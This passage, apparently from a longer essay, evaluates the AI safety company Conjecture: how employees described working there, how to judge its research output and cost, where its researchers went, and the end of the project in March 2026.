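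Accounts of working at Conjecture conflicted. A current employee said that he enjoyed the job and had grown a lot in it, and that all six colleagues he had asked felt the same. A former employee recommended the company, particularly to people in Europe, but said the work was sometimes intense. The reader who had considered writing his own critique had come across at least half a dozen stories about working at Conjecture or thinking of doing so, and none was positive.

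Neither sample is very good. People who have stayed at a company are more likely to be happy there, and may not want to complain to a colleague who is about to post their answers. The negative stories were second-hand, and unhappy former employees may talk more than contented ones. Some people probably did well at Conjecture, and others, especially in the interpretability team, were probably glad to leave.

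### What to count

Conjecture had produced no peer-reviewed papers by June 2023, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. But counting only such papers leaves out the first sparse autoencoder report, which was a forum post.

Informal work is judged more fairly by how much others later use it. Hobbhahn knew several independent researchers who had changed direction because of Conjecture's work on singular vectors and sparse autoencoders. He thought this work was less influential than the best studies from Anthropic and Redwood, but pointed out that about three people had done it in two weeks. Omega replied that a fair comparison must also include the resources spent on all the projects that failed. The autoencoder work may also have made less difference than its influence suggests, because Anthropic was already working on something very similar.

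The cost of Conjecture's research is open to dispute. Omega compared Conjecture's team with ARC's theory group, which had only three people. Hobbhahn replied that only about eight of Conjecture's staff had worked on its public research, and not all of them full-time. If the company had 22 employees and each cost about the same, those eight accounted for at most 36 percent of the spending on staff. Only that share matters for judging how good the researchers were, but a potential funder should count all of the spending, because a donation also pays for managers, product engineers and secret projects.

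Because Conjecture kept some of its research secret, outsiders can see roughly what it spent but not everything it found. Such comparisons therefore make it look less productive than an equally good group that publishes all its work. Outsiders can't correct for this by guessing, because they don't know whether the secret research produced anything valuable, or anything at all. There is no good evidence that Conjecture ever let trusted outsiders vouch for it.

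Conjecture also helped train safety researchers. Omega thought Conjecture's sponsorship of MATS and ARENA had probably done more good than harm, though Omega wanted a more neutral sponsor. Conjecture also gave its own staff time and money for safety research, and they took what they learned to their next jobs. But some were already skilled when they arrived, so Conjecture deserves only part of the credit for their expertise. Black, for example, had led the team that built EleutherAI's largest model.

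### Where the researchers went

The first important departures were in late 2022, when the two people who wrote as janus left. Many of the interpretability researchers followed in 2023. The reader who listed his own complaints said that Leahy told the interpretability team to work on cognitive emulation instead, and most of them left. He also said that Conjecture abruptly cancelled an interpretability workshop after some guests had flown to Britain.

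Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, who had both worked on the sparse autoencoder report, went to Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Hobbhahn was therefore working with former Conjecture researchers when he replied to Omega. He was better informed than most readers, but perhaps also had a reason to think well of the research. Black later worked at the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Andrea Miotti left to run ControlAI.

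The departures seem to have hurt Conjecture more than AI safety. The people who left for Apollo, the institute and ControlAI kept working on the same danger, and Sharkey later supervised a much more convincing study of sparse autoencoders. But Conjecture had lost most of the people whose work outsiders had praised, just as it was starting a plan that needed years of difficult research.

### The end of Conjecture

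In March 2026, Leahy announced in a retrospective on his personal blog that the Conjecture project was coming to an end. He had already been advising ControlAI and now joined it as US director.

Second-hand reports describe his decision but don't give his full reasons. Buteau's summary comes closest to an explanation: a shortage of funds and commercial competition pushed the company towards a new product in 2025. The company's financial accounts are consistent with this, as Conjecture ended 2024 with only enough cash for about seven months at that year's rate of spending. To last until March 2026, it must have found more money, earned more from its products or made large cuts, but this was not enough to keep the project going.

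Money may not have been the only reason. By December 2024 Leahy and Alfour were saying that their plans depended on humanity choosing not to go straight for superintelligence. That belief is a good reason to campaign first and build later, especially for someone who thinks very little time is left, so Leahy might have moved to ControlAI even if Conjecture had been profitable. Without a full explanation from him, it's hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

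It is also unclear what happened to the rest of the company. Conjecture had 21 employees in 2024, and there is no public list of where they went. The company register still lists Leahy as a director, so the company did not legally end as soon as the project did. There is no good evidence that another firm took over Tactics or CTAC, or that Conjecture has released its secret research. Under the 2022 policy, everyone on a project's list had to agree before anyone could publish it, and many of those people had left long before the company closed.
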